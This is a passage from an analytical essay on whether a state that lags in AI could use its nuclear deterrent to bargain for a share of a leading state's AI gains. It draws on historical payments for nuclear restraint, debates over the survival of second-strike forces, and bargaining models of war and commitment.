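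Uranium sales were the clearest case of Russia being paid for its weapons. Over about twenty years, Russia converted 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme into reactor fuel, which supplied about 10% of American electricity for years, according to Russia Matters. Russia sold material it no longer needed and kept an arsenal large enough to destroy the United States.

The seven large industrial democracies also admitted Russia to their annual summits, which became the G8 in 1998, although its economy was much smaller than most of theirs. Western leaders wanted to support Boris Yeltsin's reforms and soften his objections to NATO's expansion, and Russia's standing as a nuclear power probably helped. Its nuclear arsenal did not stop the other members from suspending it in 2014, after it seized Crimea.

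### What the payers were buying

In all of these deals the payer got something besides not being attacked. North Korea froze its reactors, Ukraine sent away its warheads, and the Soviet Union accepted limits on its missiles. The IMF hoped to keep a Russian government in office that could look after the country's weapons. None of these cases is clearly tribute, meaning money given to a state that keeps its weapons, in return for its not using them.

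A plausible reason is that a country with its own survivable deterrent already has some protection against deliberate attack and need not pay for more. Deterrence does not dismantle another country's reactor or keep a bankrupt government from losing track of its warheads, which may be why countries have been willing to pay to get reactors dismantled and warheads secured.

Pakistan is the hardest case to classify. According to Volpe, its officials asked the Carter and Reagan administrations for more military aid in exchange for restraint. Pakistan enriched uranium in 1978 and was producing weapons-grade uranium in quantity by 1985. It still received large amounts of American aid in the 1980s, so the United States got little restraint for its money. But the United States gave the aid mainly because Pakistan was helping Afghan fighters against the Soviet army, and most of it stopped in 1990,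 soon after that army left Afghanistan.

Whether a deal counts as restraint or tribute also depends partly on how the two sides describe it. North Korea created the danger that it then offered to remove, which is why Volpe calls its approach blackmail. We also cannot be sure that demanding tribute never works, because few nuclear-armed states have openly asked for it, and a government that paid it would try to keep the payment secret.

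### What kind of payment a share of AI gains would be

A lagging state that demanded part of the leader's income and offered only to refrain from raising the risk of war would be asking for tribute. To make its demand more like the ones that succeeded, it would have to offer a limit the leader could check.

A lagging state could offer some of its warheads. Russia's uranium sales suggest that a state with more weapons than it needs can sell the surplus and remain secure. But that uranium was priced as fuel. In 1994 officials valued the weapons uranium of all the former Soviet nuclear states at about $12 billion, which is very little compared with the potential gains from AI. Selling the whole deterrent might bring in more, but would leave the state without one if the AI leader stopped paying.

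A state that lags in AI could also offer to limit its own AI development. Volpe's trade-off would probably apply, although he wrote only about nuclear technology. A state far behind the leader has little to give up, while one close behind has more to offer but would find it harder to prove that it had stopped and to persuade its own companies and armed forces to stop. AI is useful throughout an economy, so a country would lose more by giving it up than by giving up a plutonium plant. The best time for such a bargain may therefore come early, when a country's AI is good enough to worry the leader and inspectors can still find the large data centres it runs on.

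Volpe's successful cases are more useful to states without nuclear weapons. Japan or South Korea could offer the United States a promise to remain non-nuclear in return for guaranteed access to American AI models. This would resemble the deal over Okinawa and give the United States something it has wanted for decades. But the United States might respond as it did to South Korea in the 1970s and threaten the alliance itself.

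Finally, the leader might pay to keep a lagging nuclear state from collapsing. If AI destroyed much of that state's export income, the leader could worry about its warheads and unpaid soldiers, as the West did about Russia's. It would then have reason to send money even if nobody threatened it. Russia's experience suggests that the money would come as loans with conditions, and that the amount would depend on what was needed to prevent a collapse, not on how rich the leader had become.

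A payment that was tiny for the leader could still be large for a small recipient. If the leader's output reached $300 trillion a year, about ten times America's today, and it paid out 0.003% of it, the same share that the United States spent on North Korea in 1999, the payment would be $9 billion a year. That would transform North Korea's economy but make little difference to Russia's.

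## Whether the deterrent would survive an AI lead

A lagging state could collect yearly payments only as long as the leader had a reason to make them. If that reason is fear of the lagging state's nuclear weapons, enough of those weapons would have to stay safe from attack for decades while the leader's AI kept improving.

Predictions that technology will soon end the safety nuclear weapons provide are older than the debate about AI. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars warned in 2006, and again 17 years later, that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. No nuclear power tried to disarm another between the two warnings. Writers on AI disagree about whether a large AI lead would make an attempt more likely.

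### How a leader might escape retaliation

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes three ways for a state with a large AI lead to get round a rival's deterrent. It could destroy the rival's nuclear forces or cut them off from their commanders before the rival could respond. It could build defences that stopped whatever the rival fired back. Or it could weaken the rival through many small steps, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war.

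A first strike and a missile defence would work best together. Pimpale writes that an attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo, stop any missiles that survived, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons, all at almost the same time. A defence that could stop a few dozen missiles would be useless against a whole arsenal but might be enough if a first strike had destroyed the rest. Pimpale therefore says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, that missile defence makes the whole scheme viable.

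The gradual route leaves the rival's nuclear weapons intact. In the "Second Strike" essay's example, the United States wants independence for Taiwan. It builds up overwhelming conventional forces and uses propaganda to convince the Chinese elite that they could not win a war over the island. Deniable attacks on Chinese industry and military research widen the American lead further. China could still destroy American cities, but it would have lost Taiwan and much of its economic power. The essay compares this to the end of the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly because of the cost of an arms race, without losing a war to the United States.

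The essay's author expects highly persuasive AI to work well on ordinary people, but less well on a leader with trustworthy AI advisers. Winter-Levy was also doubtful in an 80,000 Hours interview, saying that states have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns.

Refusing to share AI gains is easier than any of this, because the leader only has to keep what it already has.

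### Why finding every weapon is so hard

Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. The attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. If an attack had only 100 independent steps, each 99% reliable, all of them would succeed about 37% of the time. If each step were 99.9% reliable, the whole attack would succeed about 90% of the time. AI might make each step that reliable, but the attacker would have to estimate the reliability from simulations, and Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could do this well.

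Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, came to a similar view in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and explained it in the 80,000 Hours interview. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could face a catastrophe. Submarines are hard to find because they are quiet, the ocean is enormous and noisy, and seawater blocks radar. Attacking the other side's communications might delay its response, and Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker. But some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the crew what to do if Britain has been destroyed.

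Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, gives a more theoretical reason for doubt in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that many strategists assume AI will give commanders a complete picture of the battlefield by combining enough data. Geist objects that some of the data will be false, and that analysts need a theory of which data to distrust, which the data cannot supply. He also objects that more data requires more computation, which can grow faster than computing power, so a calculation could take far too long for a commander who must act within minutes.

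Lin points out two weaknesses in the second objection. The mathematical results apply to the worst case, which a commander may never face, and an approximate answer may take far less computation than a perfect one. Geist's theory therefore gives an attacker reason not to trust its AI completely, but does not prove that the AI would fail.

Lin emphasizes a simpler point, that the other side would respond. A state knows its own forces better than an attacker does and can test ways of hiding them against simulated attacks. When radar made bombers visible, air forces learned to jam it and fly low. When the superpowers built missile defences, they also put several warheads on each missile. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives examples, such as fake satellite images and underwater drones that imitate submarines.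 *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026), a RAND report that Geist co-wrote, also recommends that the American military use AI for deception.

Fearon also doubts that a perfect missile defence would end the danger, because nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

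### What cheaper weapons would change

Pimpale agrees that disarming a nuclear power has been infeasible so far, but he thinks the obstacle is expense and that AI could remove it. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. Dense networks of satellites and underwater drones could then track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down missiles that survived an attack.

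His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralizing it. If a missile costs $1 million, the defender loses the race when each interceptor costs $10 million and wins it when each costs $100,000. Getting from the first price to the second takes a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold one. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

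It is also unclear whether automating intellectual work would cut costs tenfold. According to Pimpale, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending at two rocket launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, and administration and sales account for another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of this work for free, the companies would still have 31% to 51% of their costs, so their prices might fall by a factor of two or three. The remaining costs include engineers whom AI could replace, but also technicians and materials. But Pimpale argues that components are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. He also expects larger savings in defence, where security rules and paperwork add to the cost. A tenfold fall is therefore possible,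 but it would require savings throughout the supply chain.

The leader may not need interceptors to be cheaper than missiles, though. In Davidson's example, the larger economy ended up 128 times the size of the smaller. A state that much richer could spend $10 million to stop each $1 million missile and still afford more interceptors than its rival could afford missiles. Pimpale's argument is stronger for a country that has become much richer than for one that has only become better at engineering.

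Existing missile defences are very far from stopping a large nuclear attack. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors that could stop a long-range missile, each with 55% accuracy. Winter-Levy said that American officials were discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The United States could afford the system if its cost fell tenfold, to $350 billion, but it would still not stop Russia's missiles.

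Pimpale thinks a superpower could afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, and the "Second Strike" essay estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer of the faster missiles that other countries have. They might therefore stop what a first strike left of a small arsenal, but not a large arsenal that was still mostly intact.

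### Speed, and whether the lagging state has AI too

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. According to the "Second Strike" essay, a first strike probably would not be reliable enough on its own, even for a state with a large technological lead. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing deterrents and start an arms race to restore them. They disagree mostly about whether the lagging state could repair its deterrent as fast as the leader found new weaknesses in it.

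Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster than the adaptation, there will be periods when a deterrent is vulnerable. This happened in a limited way during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But it could never track them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

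One view is that AI would make periods when one nuclear power has a large lead in military technology much more dangerous. Intercontinental missiles improved slowly enough for each superpower to adjust. If the United States had had modern ones in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. An AI that compressed decades of military research into a few years could create a similar gap.

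New designs still have to be built, and armed forces have to learn to use them. The essay notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, was three years. Winter-Levy adds that governments would want to test a new capability and rewrite their plans before risking the country's survival on it. Rivals could see thousands of new satellites and begin to respond. They might not notice better software for analysing the leader's existing images, so Winter-Levy thinks a sudden improvement in intelligence analysis could open a more serious gap. The Modern War Institute article adds that nobody would have a clear signal that a rival had reached superintelligence. AI leaves no trace like the radioactive particles that American and British aircraft collected in 1949 to detect the first Soviet nuclear test.

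The essay argues that the deterrent's survival depends most on whether the lagging state has good AI of its own. Nuclear weapons give a state time, and a state with its own AI industry can use that time to find better ways to protect them. A state without one will eventually run out of ways to do so. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more optimistic, because many countermeasures are simple. Covering roads with netting, building decoy launchers or driving the real ones faster does not require a frontier model.

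Both claims could be true over different periods. Netting and decoys may defeat surveillance for the next ten years, and a poor state can keep adding them. But an opponent with better AI could learn to see through each trick, and the lagging state would keep needing new ones. Nobody can yet say whether simple tricks would always be available. If they ran out, the lagging state would have even more reason to ask for technology instead of money.

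### Whether doubt alone would protect the lagging state

A nuclear deterrent could still work even if it might not survive an attack. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported with certainty the location of all of China's nuclear weapons. The president might not believe the report, or might believe it and still be unwilling to risk the country on it.

The first-strike formula given earlier shows how sure of success a leader would have to be before striking. In the first example of resolve, the leader would lose 10 by handing over the share and 1,000 from nuclear retaliation. Striking is then better than sharing only if the chance of success is at least 1,000/1,010, or 99%. If the lagging state demanded 100 instead, the required chance would fall to 91%, so a larger demand makes a first strike more attractive.

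Whether a strike is worthwhile depends heavily on what happens if it fails. Winter-Levy describes a long-running disagreement over how much the number of surviving weapons matters. Most academic experts think it matters little once some weapons are sure to survive, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. The US government has long preferred *damage limitation*, trying to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible, on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. If a partly successful strike cut the leader's loss from 1,000 to 300, a leader facing a demand for 100 would do better to strike than to meet it, given a 75% chance of complete success.

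These figures leave out the people the strike itself would kill. Pimpale thinks that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce those deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands, a number that governments have accepted in other wars. That would weaken an important restraint on attacking. But Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not want to be the aggressor and thought the public would not tolerate an attack. A state leading in AI that could refuse to share its gains would have even less reason to attack.

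Doubt can also frighten the lagging state. Mueller argues that stability depends on what governments believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its deterrent might attack first. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but worries that in a crisis each side might fear the other was about to launch. According to the Modern War Institute article, confusion about the nuclear balance could encourage an arms race but also make a first strike look too risky.

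### What the lagging state could ask for, and when

If the deterrent lasts, as Fearon expects, the lagging state can make its demand at any time, and the leader gains nothing by stalling. But a state that is safe from conquest would struggle to make a believable threat of war over income.

If the deterrent is going to fail, the lagging state has to make its demand while the weapons still work. Suppose fear of the weapons is worth 100 a year to it, and the weapons will remain survivable for ten years. An agreement that lasted as long as the fear would bring in 1,000, but if the leader stretched the talks over four years, only 600 would be left. The leader could do this without refusing the demand, by asking for studies, inspections and more meetings. The lagging state would have to give the leader a reason to settle quickly, probably by raising the risk of war early, when the leader might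 still see the dispute as purely about money.

Pimpale also doubts that the leader would sign a treaty limiting the interceptors, satellites or military AI that were weakening the deterrent, because such a treaty would help only the lagging side.

A weakening deterrent can make the lagging state more dangerous for a while. To protect its weapons, it might disperse them, let junior officers launch them, or keep them ready to fire at short notice. According to the Modern War Institute article, North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Winter-Levy warns that such measures make accidents more likely. The leading state might pay for a safer arrangement, much as the United States paid North Korea to freeze its reactors, or offer to stop threatening the weapons.

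The worst case for bargaining is that the two governments disagree about how long the deterrent will last. A lagging state that expected to lose its deterrent within five years would make urgent demands and take large risks to get them met. If the leading state expected the deterrent to last another thirty years, it would see no reason for the urgency and might think the threats were a bluff. Even if it were right, it could not easily prove this without revealing how much it knew about the weapons.

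## Why a promised share might not be paid

The fourth premise, that some arrangement would hold both sides to the deal, requires each side to prefer keeping the deal to breaking it. The leader might stop paying once it no longer feared the lagging state's weapons, and the lagging state might take the payments and then ask for more.

### When the leader cannot promise enough

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) studies two states that divide a stream of benefits while one of them grows stronger. The weakening state could fight now, while its chances are still good. To prevent this, the rising state has to offer at least as much as fighting would bring, and it may have to promise part of that for later years. By then it may be strong enough to break the promise. If the promises the rising state would have reason to keep are worth too little, the weakening state attacks, even though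 both states would have preferred a deal.

In an AI race, the leader is the rising state. The lagging state is weakening, but it can still do damage that it may be unable to do later.

Suppose two states have gains of 100 to divide in each of two periods, one before the leader's AI pulls decisively ahead and one after. By attacking now, the lagging state could halt the leader's programme and hold 60 in each period, but it would lose 10 in the attack. If it waits, the leader can give it at most all 100 in the first period. In the second, the lagging state gets only what it can still enforce, which depends on its deterrent.

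| | Attack now | Wait, and the deterrent fades | Wait, and the deterrent lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 60 | at most 100 | at most 100 |
| Second period | 60 | 5 | 30 |
| Cost of attacking | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for the lagging state | 110 | at most 105 | at most 130 |

If the deterrent fades, even the most generous offer falls short of the 110 needed to keep the lagging state from attacking. If the deterrent lasts, the leader can make a deal without giving up everything in the first period, because 80 then and 30 later would add up to 110.

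The leader also loses when the deal fails. Suppose the attack would leave it with 40 in each of the two periods, less a one-time loss of 10, for a total of 70. If it instead gave the lagging state 100 now and 15 later, it would keep 85, and the lagging state would get 115 rather than the 110 from attacking. But nobody would believe that the leader would give 15 later when the lagging state could enforce only 5.

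Powell's rule for the most that a rising state can credibly offer can be written as

G + δ(F − M).

G is the value of today's gains, and F is the value of all later gains. M is what the rising state could later secure by force, and δ is the weight both states give the next period relative to this one. In the example, δ is 1 and the leader could later secure 95 by force, so the limit is 100 + (100 − 95), or 105.

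Powell also applies the rule to a model of Fearon's that has no last period. Let Δ be the rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war and d the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If both states are very patient, the weakening one attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy a fifth, the rise has to exceed 25 points, and if it would destroy half, no rise is large enough. By this formula, falling behind in AI would never justify an all-out nuclear war, but it might justify sabotage or an attack on data centres. The formula assumes the weakening state makes the offers and so keeps everything the two save by not fighting. If the leader kept most of those savings, the lagging state would be quicker to attack.

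An advantage to striking first causes a similar problem. In Powell's analysis, a state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to attack first, which shifts power towards the opponent. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, talks between very patient states break down once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first. Two states whose nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate would have little to gain by striking first, but AI that could find hidden missiles would bring the problem back.

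The two-period example leaves out growth, which could make a deal easier. If AI made the second period's gains ten times larger and the lagging state could still enforce 5% of them, it would get 50 in that period, and waiting would be worth up to 150. An attack that halted the leader's programme would presumably halt the growth too, so attacking would still be worth 110. A government that mainly wanted income would wait, but one that feared domination might attack anyway because it would prefer 60% of a small total to 5% of a large one.

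### Demands that come back

Powell uses Britain in the 1930s to show that war can follow when a government learns what its opponent wants. Britain and France made ever larger concessions, hoping to satisfy Hitler. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". By then Britain was fairly sure that no concession it could accept would be enough. A state leading in AI might come to the same conclusion about a lagging state that kept making new demands.

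Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, argue that when neither side can make binding promises, a single large payment is unlikely to keep the peace, because the aggressor is usually just as able to attack after receiving it. A stream of payments can work, since the aggressor would lose the later ones by going to war. The victim keeps paying as long as this costs less than a war and it believes that cutting the payments would cause one. They report that some medieval cities made yearly payments to stronger neighbours, and that the Mongols used fairly small forces to collect regular tribute across most of their empire.

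The leader would therefore want to pay the 80 in instalments, so that it always had something to withhold if the lagging state made a new demand. The lagging state would want most of it at the start, as in the two-period example, because the leader could stop paying once the deterrent had faded.

The Mongols could expect to profit from the wars they threatened, but a lagging state would lose a nuclear war. Schwarz and Sonin find that threatening a war one would lose brings in nothing, even over an unlimited time, if the only choices are peace and all-out war. They suggest that a country might extract more with an air force than with a nuclear bomb that could do the same damage, because the air force could do it a little at a time.

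Schwarz and Sonin get a very different result when the threatening side can take a visible step that carries a small chance of war. In the case of AI gains, the leader would pay a fixed sum every year. If it missed a payment, the lagging state would take the dangerous step and repeat it until the payments resumed. If the lagging state ever let a missed payment pass, the leader would conclude that it will not act and would never pay again. Each time the lagging state acts, it is therefore protecting all of its future income, which can make the risk worthwhile. Schwarz and Sonin show that it could collect almost any yearly sum smaller than the leader's yearly loss from a war.

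The step must not be too dangerous for the state that takes it. If the payment is b a year and a war would cost the lagging state D a year, the step is worth taking when

(1 − p) × b ≥ p × D,

where p is the chance that the step leads to war. With a payment of 10 and a loss of 100, p can be up to about 9%, the same limit that Powell's formula for resolve gave. A leader that kept refusing would face the step again and again. At a risk of 1% each time, about 70 steps would bring the chance of war to one half.

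Schwarz and Sonin illustrate divisible threats with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who blackmailed Louis XV. D'Eon had secret letters about the king's plans to invade Britain. Publishing them would have ruined d'Eon as well, so the king at first ignored the demands. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with small extracts and hints, any of which might have led the British to look for the letters. The king gave in and granted d'Eon an allowance and permission to stay in England.

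The same model allows many other outcomes. In one, the leader never pays and the lagging state never acts. In another, the lagging state takes a dangerous step every five years, even though the leader has paid, because the lagging state's threat would otherwise lose credibility. If each step carried a 1% risk of war, the chance of war within fifty years would be almost 10%. The model does not determine which outcome two real governments would reach.

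It also lets the leader only pay or refuse, although a real leader could take dangerous steps of its own. The historical record is closer to the outcome without payments. Gleditsch, describing a book by the political scientist Dan Reiter, writes that there are essentially no historical instances of brinkmanship leading to successful coercion.

### Why technology is harder to hand over than money

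A payment can also change the next negotiation. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory. Each state's current share determines its chance of winning a war in the next round, so every concession makes the next demand harder to resist. A state might therefore have reason to fight at once instead of making the first concession.

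Fearon finds that it does not, as long as small transfers change the military odds only slightly. The state making demands can always ask for a piece too small to be worth a war, and then ask for another. He uses Schelling's term for this, "salami tactics". In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the size of each slice is

c(1 − δ)².

Here c is the cost of war to the state giving way, as a multiple of one period's income from the whole territory, and δ is again the weight on the next period. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, each slice is 1% of the territory, so a state that started with half would lose everything in about fifty rounds. More patient states give up smaller slices because they care more about the later demands that each concession makes possible.

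How far the concessions go depends on how much a little extra territory helps in war. If it helps a great deal, the state that starts out weaker eventually loses all or nearly all of its territory. If it helps only a little, the concessions stop at a stable division near the middle. This is because the conceding state weakens slowly while each remaining piece matters more to it, so eventually it would rather fight than give up another.

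Sharing income from AI is like giving up territory that hardly affects the odds of winning a war, while sharing the technology is like giving up territory that affects them strongly. Money can buy weapons, but this takes time and the leader can stop paying. Engineers who have learned to build advanced chips or train leading models keep that knowledge, and can use it to protect submarines, attack computer networks or compete with the leader's companies.

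Suppose the leader gives a lagging state either money or technology that the leader values at 20. If it gives money, the lagging state can enforce a payment of 30 in the next period. If it gives technology, the lagging state grows stronger and can enforce a payment of 45. The leader gives up 50 in total with money and 65 with technology, so it would rather pay up to 35 in money now than hand over the technology.

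But sharing technology might make a deal possible when money alone could not. In the two-period example, no deal was possible because the lagging state's deterrent would fade, leaving it able to enforce a share of only 5 later. If the leader shared enough technology to keep that deterrent working, the lagging state could enforce 30 later and would accept 80 now, including the value of the technology. The leader would keep 90 in all, compared with 70 after an attack. A leader that took the danger of attack seriously might therefore do better to help its rival maintain its deterrent, while one that thought the rival was bluffing would give it neither money nor technology.

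Fearon's result depends on the odds of winning a war changing smoothly. His exception is a piece of territory, such as the far side of a mountain range or river, that suddenly gives its owner a large military advantage. Two states may then go to war because no slice is small enough to offer. Powell examines this exception in a model where war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If the state giving way also makes the offers, patient states fight only if the odds jump by at least d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If the other side makes the offers, a jump of any size can be enough.

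A leading AI model could be a prize of this kind, because anyone with access to its weights, the numbers produced by training, can copy them all at once. By contrast, the leader could hand over chips and data centres in stages, and stop if the recipient began to look dangerous.

Schwarz and Sonin find that payments that strengthen the recipient can fail to prevent war when both governments dislike risk. In their example, war would always bring the aggressor 2 units a year more than it already receives, so each payment raises the amount needed to keep the peace. The victim would have to increase its payments by about 0.64 units every year forever, and it does better to fight at once. If neither side minds risk, some schedule of payments always prevents war. In one of their cases, an aggressor that could gain 1 unit a year by war at the start ends up receiving about 1.6 a year.

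### Whether the lagging state would attack first

In the two-period example, the lagging state attacks the leader's AI programme when it cannot trust the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that estimates of how likely such an attack is vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives reasons to expect an attack on a country racing to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would let one country overcome every other country's deterrent, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. The rival would have to attack before the system was finished. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that neither side would want the war to spread. The paper argues that a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand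 the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. It also acknowledges that other states could probably keep up if AI improved military power gradually. The danger therefore comes from a sudden shift in power, as in Powell's theory.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios in which the race might lead to a preventive war. They conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms, but that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the newsletter Import AI's interpretation, the study shows that the danger depends on whether people believe in powerful AI.

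If they are right about monopolies, the leader might be more likely to attack than the lagging state. This fits Powell's theory, because a country with a monopoly would start to lose ground once others caught up. The leader would also have another reason not to share technology, since the recipient might become the rival it later wanted to attack. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in the standard models a rising state never starts a war, because it gains by waiting. Germany and Japan were both rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway.

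According to Powell, a leader might also attack because of the cost of keeping the peace. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. He worried that the cost "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, and that the United States might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. In Powell's model, if two very patient states together spend 10% of their resources on defence every year, at least one of them prefers to fight when war would destroy less than 10% of those resources. A yearly payment to a lagging state would add to the leader's costs. But a nuclear war would destroy far more than a tenth of the leader's resources, so this reasoning would matter only if the leader expected a disarming strike to succeed.

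*Demonstrating Restraint* offers several reasons why a lagging state might hold back. It might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. It might also expect any American lead to be temporary. Doubt also matters in the two-period example, where the lagging state does better to wait unless it is more than 80% sure that its deterrent will fade, because a lasting deterrent would let it enforce 30.

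The same paper explains why the leader's promises would be hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today, in money or reputation, might look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. A government might also be sincere when it signs but later be replaced by an insincere one, or become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. A rich leader might keep making a fixed yearly payment because it had become trivial, but by then the payment would be a tiny share of the gains.

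Rulers' desire to stay in power can also prevent a deal. Powell shows that rulers may choose war when winning would improve their chances of staying in power, even if the country would be better off with a settlement. The rulers of a lagging state might expect economic decline to remove them from power. A payment to the country would reassure them only if it also helped keep them in office.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that uncertainty is dangerous. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so they are likely to disagree about who is ahead. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems, and both sides might expect to win. The paper also reports some reasons for optimism, including that spies might make any lead short-lived and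 that advanced AI could help countries monitor agreements and make binding commitments. A lagging state that doubts whether AI matters militarily is therefore likely to wait, while one that believes it matters but cannot tell how far behind it is may be the most dangerous.

An attack would also have to have a lasting effect. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticize the standard theory for not explaining how fighting solves the problem that caused the war, unless it destroys one side completely. After an attack on its data centres, the leader in AI would still have its engineers and money, and could rebuild. In the two-period example, the attack was worth 110 because it held the leader back in both periods. If it worked only in the first, the lagging state would get 60, lose 10 by fighting, and enforce a share of 5 in the second, for a total of 55, so it would do better to accept almost any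 reasonable offer.

Some writers propose discouraging attacks by making them less useful. RAND researchers propose AGI Rideout, a strategy that includes making the American AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, in place of threats to attack AI projects. Suppose resilience reduced what the lagging state could hold after an attack from 60 to 50 in each period. Attacking would then be worth 90 to that state, and the leader could prevent it by giving the state 85 now and 5 later, even if the deterrent was fading. The leader could build resilience without an agreement. This would make war less likely, but it would also reduce what the lagging state could demand for not attacking.

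## Forms of settlement and what would enforce them

Writers on AI have proposed several arrangements that might hold a leading state to its promises once it no longer fears a lagging state's nuclear weapons. Most had American allies or China in mind, not a state making nuclear threats. But their proposals include penalties short of nuclear war, and the fourth premise is weak without such penalties.

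### Benefits and power

The distinction between benefit-sharing and power-sharing comes from *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen's essay on what the United States could offer other governments in return for agreements on AI. Justen counts medical technology and monitored use of American models as benefits, and model weights, offensive weapons and a veto over the development of the strongest AI as power.

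The line between sharing benefits and sharing power is fuzzy, as Justen admits. A seat on an ethics commission is a benefit, but it becomes power if it comes with a real vote on what to build. Even money becomes power if there is enough of it and the giver cannot take it back. Justen thinks benefits alone might not persuade a state to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme.

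The value of a promise also depends on whether the recipient can tell that it has been kept. A government can confirm that cash has arrived much more easily than it can judge the quality of a model it uses over the internet, which the leader could make worse without cutting off access. Justen lists ways to limit shared models, such as offering one that is one to three generations old, slowing it down, or capping the number of copies.

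To make promises more believable, Justen suggests small steps that each side can reverse. For example, China might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. Governments could also put money in escrow with a neutral party, which might give it to the other side if the depositor cheated. But Justen warns that such tools may stop working as the leader approaches a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader deposits 100 when its AI gains are 1,000 a year, and the gains later reach 100,000 a year, it would earn back a lost deposit in about nine hours. A deposit of shares in its AI companies would work better, because their value would grow with the gains.

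### Payments and shares in AI companies

Yearly payments are the simplest settlement. The lagging state would notice a missed payment at once, but the leader could stop paying at any time. A sum fixed in dollars would also shrink relative to the leader's economy. Justen mentions tying payments to a percentage of the profits on an index of AI companies.

Shares would similarly keep pace. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that AGI be developed by companies with shareholders from around the world, under rules that include protection against expropriation. Foreign governments could buy shares too. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, an online summary, Bostrom thinks the model is robust because it relies on property rights that have already worked in practice. Davidson (2026), writing for Forethought, suggests that middle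 powers could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in leading AI companies once they go public, and ask for guaranteed access to their models in return.

If a lagging state held 1% of a company worth $1 trillion and the company's value rose a hundredfold, the stake would grow from $10 billion to $1 trillion without a new negotiation. The state would also have a reason not to wreck something it partly owned. By Powell's formula for resolve, a state that would lose 100 in a war would accept up to a 9.1% risk of war to gain another 10. If it also held shares worth 20 that the war would wipe out, it would accept only up to 7.7%. Shares would therefore discourage new demands, though only slightly.

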